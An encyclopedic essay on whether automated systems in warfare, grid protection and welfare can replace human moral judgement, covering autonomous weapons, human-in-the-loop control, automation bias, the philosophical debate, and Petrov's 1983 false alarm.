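# Automated decisions in war, critical infrastructure and government without human moral judgement

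## What automated systems decide, and what human judgement is thought to add

Automated decision-making means letting a machine choose an action, or narrow the choice, where a person used to decide. Armed forces use software to find and rank targets. Power networks contain devices that cut off whole districts to prevent a wider blackout, and welfare offices run programs that approve or refuse claims. Critics in all these fields worry that a machine can't feel for the person affected, sense that something is wrong, or notice that a case is odd, as a soldier, an engineer or a caseworker can.

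That worry raises two questions. The first is whether automated systems choose differently from the people who would otherwise choose. The second is whether a human supervisor notices and corrects the system when it chooses worse. Both questions require a comparison with people as they are. In an article defending autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics assume a human who sees the world accurately and reasons well, and that the soldiers who go to war are not like this.

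### Weapons, advisers and relays

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and a reading that matches a general "target profile" triggers the strike. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. One example is Israel's Harpy, which Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, listed in a 2013 report as a "fire-and-forget" weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. The person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy radars in an area but doesn't choose which ones.

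Automated decisions do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US military's categories of weapon autonomy depend more on the operator's role than on how advanced the technology is.

A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, gathers data, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. In a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways sketch how such a tool might work. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. If the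 target is about to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only the aircraft already overhead, which may mean a bigger bomb and a higher estimate of harm. An officer then weighs the extra harm against the risk of losing the target. The officer makes a real choice, but the software has already selected and ranked the possible targets, and the officer never considers any it left out.

Fixed protective automation is much simpler. A device performs one preset action when a measurement crosses a preset limit. The under-frequency relay in an electricity substation is a typical example. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and if it falls far enough, generators disconnect themselves and the whole network can collapse. The relay prevents this by cutting off a block of customers first. It does not rank or identify them. Engineers chose the districts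 long before the emergency, and if someone in one of them now depends on a ventilator at home, the frequency reading does not show this. Heyns would call such a device "automatic", a term he reserved for machines in structured, predictable surroundings. He used "autonomous" for machines that work in open, changing surroundings, where their actions may be hard to predict.

The borders between these categories are disputed. The Phalanx gun on American warships automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles. The ICRC counts close-in guns of this kind as autonomous weapons, though they also sound like protective automation. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) described automatic defences as only "precursors" and said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Both the technology and the definition have changed since then, and the ICRC now considers autonomous weapons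 to be in use in current wars, mostly against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians.

Governments have moved towards the broader reading. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said in September 2026 that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. On that view, a defensive purpose would not exempt a gun. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and would treat the targeting software itself as part of the weapon. This draws attention to the software, where much of the choosing of targets now happens, but it risks blurring the important difference between systems whose choices a person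 can still refuse and those that allow no refusal.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target or problem, deciding and acting. The usual wording, close to that of Human Rights Watch, gives a person three possible positions:

- **In the loop:** the system acts only when a person approves the action.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
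- **Out of the loop:** no person can intervene in time.

An officer who must sign a targeting list is in the loop, but no one is in the loop for the relay, or for the Harpy once it has been launched.

These labels describe a formal arrangement, and practice may differ. Heyns pointed out that a machine may finish processing in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot practically access, so that a person nominally on the loop is in fact out of it. For that reason, Human Rights Watch classes weapons with little human supervision as fully autonomous. Because formal and actual supervision can differ in this way, many governments and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to be answerable for what a system does.

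A person's position in relation to the loop also depends on where one draws it. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set region of sky, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the launch, but nobody is if it is drawn around only the last seconds of flight. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the phrase is appealing because it expresses the relation between people and automated processes so simply, and observes that finding ourselves in or on the loop is reassuring. That is probably too reassuring if nobody has asked which part of the process the loop covers.

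### Sympathy, moral intuition and situational judgement

"Human judgement" covers at least three different things, though people who want a human in the loop often speak of it as one. A system might lack one of them and have a passable substitute for another.

Sympathy is being moved by another person's suffering, so that harm to them weighs more heavily against acting. Human Rights Watch treats it as a check on killing that operates outside the law. It argues that people are more reluctant to hurt someone they identify with, and that a dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to fear that they will refuse. Joanna Wilson, a lecturer in law, argues more broadly in *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025) that empathy and caution help commanders perceive nuance and restrain violence.

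Wilson concedes much of the objection that emotions also produce revenge killings and deliberate cruelty. Heyns listed revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice and fear among the things that would not drive a robot, and added that robots do not rape. Wilson answers that opaque AI systems are no more predictable than people. Even if she is right, this shows only that AI has no advantage in predictability, not that soldiers' emotions do more good than harm overall, which is an empirical question.

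Moral intuition is a quick sense that an act is wrong, before any explicit reasoning or rule. It can lead people to reject an option that no rule forbids. Drone Wars' *Book review* of *Army of None*, by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, retells a case from Afghanistan in 2004. A girl of five or six, herding a couple of goats, circled Scharre's patrol in the mountains. The soldiers realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. By Scharre's reading of the laws of war, she was taking part in the fighting and they could lawfully have shot her, but they did not.

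Situational judgement is seeing which facts of a particular case matter, including facts that no rule or dataset covers. In an example from the ICRC, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce similar sensor readings, though killing the first would be a crime. People also make such mistakes. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, they mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men.

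### A building with bicycles outside

An invented case shows how the three differ. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, gives a building a 0.93 probability of being military. The rule in force permits a strike above 0.90, but an officer looking at the drone picture sees children's bicycles by the door.

Two rules of war apply to the choice. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker in doubt must also presume that a normally civilian building, such as a house, is civilian. The ICRC maintains that such judgements cannot be reduced entirely to a formula, so it would presumably object to the 0.90 rule itself, regardless of the bicycles. This example assumes that the rule stands despite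 that objection.

A threshold like this contains a hidden weighing of harms. Let $B$ be the benefit of destroying a real military building, $C$ the harm of destroying a civilian one, and $p$ the probability that the building is military. Striking does more good than harm, on this crude account, when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{B}.$$

A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so whoever wrote the rule has in effect treated wrongly destroying a home as nine times as bad as correctly destroying a target is good. A score of 0.93 gives odds of about 13.3 to 1, which is above the threshold, so the strike goes ahead.

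Sympathy raises $C$, because the officer thinks of the children and gives the harm more weight. An increase to about one and a half times the original value is enough to push $C/B$ past 13.3, and the officer then calls off the strike.

Situational judgement can change the estimate of $p$. Suppose children's bicycles stand outside one military building in twenty and one civilian building in four. Because they are five times as common outside civilian buildings, seeing them lowers the odds that the building is military from 13.3 to about 2.7, and the probability to roughly 0.73. This assumes that the score did not already reflect the bicycles. If it did, the officer is counting the same evidence twice. The bicycles also suggest that children may be in or near the building even if it is military. The classifier never estimated this, and it matters for proportionality.

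Moral intuition is harder to fit into the inequality. Even if a second sensor raised the score to 0.99 and a lawyer found the expected harm proportionate, the officer might still refuse to go ahead with children there. The officer would have ruled the act out without any change in the evidence or the weights. This may be wise, or it may be a mistake, since the building might hold rockets that will kill other children tomorrow, and an intuition comes without an argument that anyone could check.

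In the original case, all three lead to the same refusal. An observer who saw only that refusal, or only a machine holding back, could not tell which of the three was the cause.

The weight is the easiest part of this for engineers to supply. They can raise $C$, or set a higher threshold for any building with signs of children, with one line of code. The change is just as easy to reverse next month if the war is going badly, and a machine will apply the new setting where a soldier might balk. The machine lacks the feeling at any setting, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters if the choices are the same.

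Engineers can program a prohibition when somebody has foreseen the case. Heyns describes a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for an "ethical governor", a component that would hold military robots to the laws of war. If Scharre read the law correctly, a governor that enforced only the law would have allowed a robot to shoot the girl with the goats. Engineers could add a ban on shooting children, or train a model on people's verdicts about thousands of cases and apply it to new ones. That model would learn the prejudices in those verdicts as well as the scruples.

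Automated systems can partly learn to notice the bicycles, and the older literature is out of date on this point. A narrow classifier trained on roof shapes and vehicle tracks ignores bicycles. Engineers can add them to the training data, but they would then have to add washing lines, queues for bread and an endless list of other signs. Heyns wrote in 2013 that robots lack common sense and intuition. Current language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, often accept photographs too. They can pick out a child's bicycle without anyone having listed bicycles in advance, but whether they give it the right importance needs to be tested.

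Autonomous weapons face another obstacle that better perception does not obviously remove. Scharre argued in a 2018 ICRC post that a person may delegate particular targeting tasks to a machine, but not the judgement that an attack is lawful. To make that judgement, the person needs enough information about the specific attack, and an officer who launches a weapon at noon cannot know what will be outside a building at three o'clock.

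### The officer and the score

Suppose now that the rule requires the officer's approval, which puts the officer in the loop. Two opposite errors become possible.

Automation bias is following a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The officer might see the bicycles and approve anyway, because 0.93 is a high probability and presumably reflects all the evidence. Or the officer might never look at the door because the screen shows no warning about civilians. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be worst when a system condenses many steps of analysis into a single recommendation and the pace is fast. A single probability, like the officer's 0.93, is close to the most condensed form that analysis can take.

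Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer who remembers one terrible strike may distrust all of the system's later scores and judge by eye instead, which may be less accurate. Advice to trust the machine less would reduce over-reliance on it but worsen algorithm aversion.

It matters which recommendations the officer refuses. If a hundred buildings each score 0.93 and the scores are accurate, seven of them are civilian. Vetoing ten buildings at random would spare, on average, less than one of those seven, while vetoing the ten with bicycles, washing lines or prams outside might spare most of the seven.

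## Philosophical arguments: does it matter that a machine cannot feel or judge?

Some critics of autonomous weapons predict that machines will choose worse than people. Others hold that a machine should not decide to kill even if it chooses exactly as a conscientious soldier would. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them. A better sensor might settle the empirical question without settling the moral one. Most critics make both claims, and a good reply to one often does not answer the other.

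### Laws written for people

Asaro argues that the laws of war presuppose that people will apply them. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules on whom an army may attack require a great deal of interpretation. A civilian loses protection from attack by "directly participating in hostilities", for which ICRC guidance sets three tests. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people. It must cause that harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a coordinated operation. Its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A sensor could have detected the radio carried by the girl who circled Scharre's patrol with her goats, but applying the tests also means working out what she was telling her listeners and what they were about to do with the information.

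Proportionality is harder still, because there is no agreed value for a life or a hilltop. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, takes a distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The easy problem is to pick the bomb that will kill the fewest children in a school near the target, which software could conceivably do. The hard problem is to decide whether the target justifies any attack near a school. On Asaro's account, the law prescribes no calculation for this decision but imposes a duty to consider the harm the attack will do, and a machine that produces the right answer does not fulfil that duty for anyone.

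Asaro then moves from arguing about what machines can do to arguing from principle. He argues that justice consists partly in the right to question a rule and to ask another person whether it fits the case. On this view, an automated system could not acceptably replace a human judge or combatant, however well it performed.

Heller answers that applying the law of targeting often takes much less insight than this. In a war between states, soldiers wear uniforms, and the enemy may lawfully attack a uniformed soldier at any time, even while the soldier is asleep, unless the soldier has surrendered, has been captured or is too badly wounded to fight. Telling a uniform from a shirt is object recognition and doesn't require guessing what the wearer intends. This is a fair reply for wars between regular armies, but it does little for patrols like Scharre's, where fighters and farmers may dress alike.

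Asaro's premise also does not fully support his conclusion. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions assumed that combatants would be human because there were no others, but that assumption does not amount to a ban on machines. Asaro himself proposes a new treaty to make the requirement explicit, which suggests that the existing text leaves room for doubt.

His practical point is harder to dismiss. If a machine became better than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, an army could use it to advise soldiers and leave the decision with them, gaining accuracy without giving up human authority. This arrangement works only where there is time and a way to consult someone. The philosopher Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), notes that submarines must avoid communicating to escape detection, and that air combat may depend on decisions made in seconds. The person must also contribute to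 the decision. Asaro warns that a poorly trained operator who has to approve a rapid stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton".

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

A second argument that machines will choose wrongly comes from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. In outline it runs:

1. No list of rules captures moral judgement.
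2. A machine can only follow a list of rules.
3. So no machine can replicate moral judgement.

The first premise is plausible. Even a rule like "never shoot a child" seems to need an exception when a child is about to set off a bomb in a market. That exception needs exceptions of its own, and somebody still has to recognise when the rule applies. Sparrow adds that philosophers' systems are only sketches of the intuitions they try to organise. He argues that a rule might separate murder from lawful killing but would not convey why murder is a great evil, because that depends on a network of moral and emotional responses.

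The second premise is outdated because it fits only machines whose engineers wrote their instructions line by line. Engineers train a neural network by showing it many examples with the right answers attached, while an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs match those answers. Nobody writes the rule the network follows, and usually nobody can work it out afterwards. People cannot write down how they recognise a face or notice that a sentence is clumsy, yet trained systems do both. So the fact that nobody can codify a skill does not prove that machines cannot acquire it.

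A defender might say that the network still follows a rule, though an enormously long one, because it computes. The first premise would then have to mean that no computation of any length could match human moral judgement, and philosophers' failure to produce a short list of rules is weak evidence for that. The defender could instead claim that real judgement requires moral experience, which a machine lacks however it got its settings. This may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to choose differently from a human.

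Learning from examples does not solve the problem of assurance. Engineers can point to the line of code that sets out a prohibition, but with a trained network they can show only how it performed on test cases, and war produces cases unlike the tests. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite research finding that data even slightly different from the training data can confound a weapon's learned behaviour, and other work finding too little recorded violence to train a deep network to detect it. In 2019, Sharkey saw no good reason to expect either programming or training to give machines an understanding of what is morally acceptable. That doubt is harder to share now that language models discuss the ethics of cases nobody listed for them, though only tests can show how they weigh civilian lives.

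### Arkin's case and the ethical governor

Arkin grants that the engineering is difficult but argues that machines could eventually keep the rules of war better than soldiers do. Machines feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge. They need not have the biases that distort human decisions, and they can have better sensors and combine reports from many sources quickly. Losing a robot is also more acceptable than losing a soldier, so a robot at a checkpoint can wait to see whether an approaching car will brake, even though a soldier who did the same might be killed. Arkin supports the comparison with surveys of American soldiers in Iraq, whose attitudes and conduct often fell short of the rules.

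His "ethical governor" borrows its name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. In outline, Arkin's design works like this:

1. A person must have authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it. Without that, the robot cannot fire at all.
2. The system compares the evidence that the target is a legitimate one with a set threshold. Below the threshold, it holds fire.
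3. It checks the proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the mission's orders positively require force against such a target. An attack that is merely not forbidden does not go ahead.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least expected harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

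The governor permits fire only when the attack has passed every check. In the earlier example, the building with children's bicycles by the door has a score that passes the threshold. If no prohibition covers the building and the orders require the attack, the decision depends on how many civilians the system expects inside. If its software does not treat bicycles as a sign of civilians, the estimate may be zero, and the governor permits fire with every check working as designed. The governor applies the rules to whatever information the sensors and classifiers supply. Sparrow makes the same objection, and adds that the design assumes an impoverished ethics of clear rules in a clear order of priority.

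Heller still sees a large benefit in it. Arkin proposes storing the permanent rules so that changing them requires special "two-key" permission. A robot built that way could not attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, whatever its commander ordered. Purves and colleagues think instead that an AI would carry out an immoral order more readily than a soldier, because it cannot judge the order to be immoral. Heller replies that soldiers can refuse such orders but seem far more likely to obey them, and cites a count of 20 places where armed groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. The two-key requirement might well stop a vengeful lieutenant, but it would not stop a government that held both keys, such as the dictatorship in Human Rights Watch's example.

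Arkin has also suggested letting an operator watch the robot's ethical reasoning and intervene, and others would have the robot call for help when its confidence is low. Sparrow objects that this gives up the speed and independence that make such weapons attractive. He also thinks it is circular, since a machine would need full ethical competence to detect when its own ethical judgement was unreliable. The circularity objection seems too strong, because a junior lawyer can often tell that a question is hard without being able to answer it, and a system can flag a scene unlike anything in its training data. But the system will miss cases in which it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, and the bicycles may be one of them.

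Sparrow concedes more to Arkin than most critics do. Undersea warfare involves few civilians, and tanks, warships and military aircraft have distinctive shapes and signatures. He accepts that autonomous weapons might prove more reliable than people against targets like these in a confined area. He worries most about attacks on enemies who can no longer fight. A gravely wounded soldier may look to a robot like one lying in ambush, and a warship with its guns destroyed may give the same radar return as before.

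He also disputes that machines would be good enough if they did better than soldiers. He argues that an army could not excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers are able and free to comply perfectly, so it is reasonable to demand that they do, even if they seldom manage it. But his example of the army is weaker than it seems, because the killings in it are deliberate or negligent. An army that had tested a weapon thoroughly, and still expected occasional errors, would be in much the same position as an army that fires artillery, which the laws of war allow.

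### Real soldiers and real machines

Heller's complaint that critics imagine a clear-sighted soldier who does not exist is strongest against the argument from compassion. He points out that the law does not need compassion, because it already forbids the deliberate killing of civilians and never requires anyone to spare an enemy who is a lawful target. He also argues that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, which kill more civilians in combat than malice does. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, a higher share than CNA found for casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Compassion also hardly operates at a distance, since a bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see the people he might pity.

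The claim about mistakes is too hasty. As in the bicycle example, sympathy makes an officer require more certainty before a strike. Someone who dreads killing a child checks again, which prevents some misidentifications. Neither side can show by argument how many it prevents, or whether fear and anger cause more, because that depends on how people have behaved.

Heller also doubts that mercy always does good. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed. They frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man could now reveal exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to murder prisoners. But he may equally have deserted the next morning. The sergeant's objection is stronger, because the risk to the trenches was foreseeable when the soldiers made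 their choice.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic answered Heller in a symposium published by the *Harvard National Security Journal*. They deny that the case against autonomous weapons depends on idealising soldiers. People made the laws of war for flawed human beings, they argue, and a machine that has no conception of a violent death does not fit those laws, however badly soldiers behave. They accuse Heller of the reverse error, comparing soldiers with all their biases to an ideal machine. He relied on a company's figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in classifying consumer products as evidence that machines can recognise clothing as well as people do. His evidence that machines can tell real guns from toys was a promotional video for a scanner, meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels, that detects weapons with "nearly 95% certainty".

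Such figures do not carry over to a battlefield. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about armed and unarmed people alike, and 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 carry guns. It will flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the 980 who are unarmed, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags have no gun. A human lookout with the same accuracy would do no better, so Heller's comparison is still the right one. But he needs figures for both humans and machines from the same streets, and a company's video supplies neither.

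Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will one day outperform people morally in battle "an article of faith". That is a reasonable comment on the evidence Heller gave, and it applies just as well to the belief that machines never will. Heller closed the exchange with a further reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), whose title sums up his view of his critics.

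### The right act without a reason

Unlike the arguments so far, which a good enough machine could in principle meet, the second objection from Purves and colleagues would apply however good the machine became. They argue that even if an autonomous weapon made exactly the choices a good soldier would make, it would not be acting for the right reasons. They compare it with a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He attacks only lawful targets and follows every rule, but something is wrong with what he does, and with an army that knowingly sends him. The machine hates no one and resembles the racist only in that it is not moved by the facts that justify the killing.

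One answer, from Heller, is that a machine does not act but carries out targeting rules that people gave it. On this view, a person has decided to kill, and that person can have excellent reasons. Armies have long attacked whatever they found within an area. For example, the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected position to make any enemy there reveal himself.

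Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who fires blind still understands what it is to kill someone, and that the systems that worry critics will select from much broader categories than a torpedo does. The second point seems stronger, because the wider the category, the less the commander's reasons explain any particular death. A commander who sends a torpedo after submarines has a reason that covers every submarine it might hit, whereas one who sends a weapon to find "fighters" in a town has a reason for killing fighters but leaves the weapon to determine who counts as one.

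The objection may also apply too widely. Neither a driverless car that brakes for a pedestrian nor a relay that blacks out a district acts for moral reasons, yet few people think these devices wrong in themselves. The three philosophers admit that such an objection may also rule out peaceful automation, though they hope that theirs does not. Reasons may matter more when the act is an intentional killing. This is a common intuition, but it needs an argument, because a person left without a ventilator also dies.

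### Respect and dignity

Sparrow argues that letting a robot choose whom to kill is wrong because it removes a relation that should hold between the killer and the killed. He starts from Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, in a way that the enemy could recognise as directed at him. If a robot chooses the target, nobody stands in that relation to the victim. Sparrow recognises, as his opponents do, that the robot may be only a tool. In that case the relation holds between the victim and the officer who launched the robot, much as it does when an officer fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

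He therefore argues instead that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes it no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow argues that most people feel sending a robot to kill expresses a similar contempt, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. If so, using such weapons is disrespectful even when they hit only lawful targets. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), published in the same journal, disputes his distinction between these weapons and accepted ones.

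Sparrow admits that an appeal to convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". Conventions change, and people who grow used to robots may stop feeling insulted by them. Sparrow also discusses a report that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did more damage. He rightly replies that a choice between two threats is not real consent. Still, if public feeling helps determine what respect requires, the feelings of people who live under the weapons should presumably count at least as much as those of survey respondents elsewhere.

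Heyns made the best-known argument from dignity. He argued that a person targeted by a machine becomes an object to be destroyed and cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. He thought that the absence of human deliberation also makes the killing arbitrary, and that the people in whose name the machine kills lose dignity too, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. In his view, these objections would hold even if machines followed the laws of war better than soldiers do.

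Heller replies that most modern killing already looks like this. People under a high-altitude bomber have no chance to plead, and in "signature strikes" drone crews have killed men without knowing their names, because the men's behaviour fitted a pattern. He adds that a victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a program launched the missile. Some might prefer the program, since begging for mercy is especially horrible when the person could grant it and refuses. Heyns could accept much of this and conclude that high-altitude bombing is undignified too. The comparison shows that critics have been inconsistent, but that does not make the newer practice right.

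Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but advises against basing the case on dignity, because the word has too many meanings. It can mean a worth that nobody can lose or a standing that humiliation takes away, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a right or the foundation of all rights. She quotes the president of KAIST, a South Korean university that faced an academic boycott in 2018, who promised to do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". It is unclear what other research that promise rules out. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity, but that so do other weapons that cause great suffering. She prefers the plainer argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, which is also the argument that technical progress could weaken most.

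### Who answers for a mistake

The "responsibility gap" is the worry that a machine may kill wrongly in a way nobody intended or could have foreseen, so that nobody is to blame. The commander may have given a lawful order and the programmer may have written reasonable software, and punishing the machine makes no sense. If a just war requires someone to answer for each wrongful death, it is wrong for armies to use such a weapon.

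Heller accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is new. War crimes require intent, knowledge or, on some accounts, recklessness, so a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance after honestly mistaking it for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. When many people help develop or use a weapon, it may even be easier to find one who knew of the danger. Suppose that a robot confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known that it could make this mistake, while the programmer who tested it did. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also ruled that a prosecutor trying a commander need not name the individual culprits, provided that they belonged to a group under the commander's control.

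On this view, what matters is whether machines make blameless errors more often than soldiers do, which turns a moral objection into one about performance. Marta Bo, replying in the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, argues that accountability gaps for targeting mistakes are inevitable. Heller could agree and add that they are also inevitable with soldiers.

His comparison is sound for criminal law, but people also answer for mistakes in other ways. An army can question the soldier who hit the ambulance, discipline him for carelessness, and take him off duty. A faulty classifier can't give evidence, and it may be installed in a thousand weapons at once. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, proposes robots that respond appropriately to human blame. Blaming such a robot might improve it, but a bereaved family would probably see that as a repair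 rather than a punishment. Asaro's suggestion is more promising. He blames the people who design a system in which no one has the time or information to be responsible, and those designers can be identified before anyone dies.

Heller would also move responsibility earlier. He wants people to certify beforehand that a weapon can lawfully carry out a given kind of mission, because they can do this calmly, away from battle. Scharre's objection to judging an attack in advance applies even more strongly here, since certification comes before the launch.

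### What a better machine would settle

Suppose a weapon killed one civilian where soldiers would have killed ten, and years of use confirmed the figure. The prediction that machines must make worse choices than people would be false, at least for that kind of mission. Fewer people would die without anyone being to blame, though some probably still would. Sparrow's argument would depend on whether people still found the weapon disrespectful. The appeals to right reasons, to Heyns's idea of dignity and to Asaro's duty to deliberate would be unaffected, because none of them depends on error rates.

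Sharkey would reject the supposition, because she holds that a machine cannot keep the laws of war without real empathy and a real understanding of human behaviour. Heller thinks a machine can perform well without such understanding. Much of the disagreement is over this point, which can be partly tested, since one can measure how a system chooses without first settling whether it understands anything.

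Better performance by machines may outweigh an objection without answering it. Purves and colleagues allow that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their concern about reasons. Others, including the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors, hold that no improvement in performance could override the demands of dignity. Heller says this position cannot be rebutted, because one either accepts its premises or does not. Anyone who accepts them should acknowledge that, in this example, doing so means 9,000 more civilian deaths.

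Asaro believes that similar arguments also apply to automated arrest, deportation, eviction and the refusal of health care. The trade-off may be less severe there, because the person affected usually survives and can object. A government can let a program make the first decision, then let anyone it refuses have a hearing before an official who can reverse the decision.

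## Historical cases: when people overruled the instruments, and when people were the failure

Past cases provide some evidence of how much good human restraint does. Defenders of human control usually cite two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, but their opponents can cite many people who behaved far worse when they had the power to hold back.

### The false alarm of September 1983

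Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Within minutes the system had reported five American missiles and, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived.

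The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the satellite on duty looked for hot rocket exhaust above a missile base in Montana. It viewed the base at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. As one cloud after another did this, the software counted more launches.

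Petrov had several reasons for doubt that the software did not take into account. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he said in an interview carried by the Sun Journal in 2004 that five made no sense to him. In another interview, quoted on the website Bright Star Sound, he said an attack would not start from a single base. He knew the satellites were new and had faults, and he was suspicious that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks. The operators of a separate detection system also told him they had seen nothing.

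All this was situational judgement, and most of it was sound, but none of it was conclusive. A few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership would have been a plausible way to begin a larger attack, and Petrov could not know that the system would report only five. The fact that ground radars had detected nothing was weaker evidence than it seems, because they could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon. That gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), *Peace Magazine*'s reprint of the article by Forden and his co-authors, adds that Petrov made up his mind in less than five minutes. At that point the radar screens would have been empty even if missiles were on their way.

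It is harder to say whether he also felt a moral reluctance, because he gave different answers in the same year. *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017) quotes him as saying in 2015 that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. But in an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he'd had no time to think about that and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. Both may be true, since he told another journalist that he had imagined the choice on earlier shifts and resolved not to unleash a war. If so, he had no need to think about it again on the night. His best-known remark, that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut, could describe a moral intuition or an engineer's hunch about a faulty machine.

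His estimate of the odds suggests that the evidence alone did not settle the matter. He repeatedly said that he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50-50. At even odds, as in the bicycle example, the right choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly confirming an attack might have started a nuclear war by accident, while wrongly dismissing one would have cost the Soviet leadership some minutes of warning. Anyone who thinks the accidental war worse should report a false alarm. This weighing needs no sympathy, since a cold strategist could do it. (Petrov gave these odds decades later, so they may not be quite what he thought at the time.)

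The popular story also exaggerates how much depended on him. He did not control any missiles, and the alert had apparently gone to the general staff automatically. At least three more levels of command would have assessed it before anyone acted. Soviet planners had organised their forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on those forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars in any case. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought instead that the whole Soviet system expected an attack that year, and that its leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. The known Soviet procedures favour Dvorkin's view, but nobody can be sure what frightened leaders would have done if their own duty officer had confirmed the warning.

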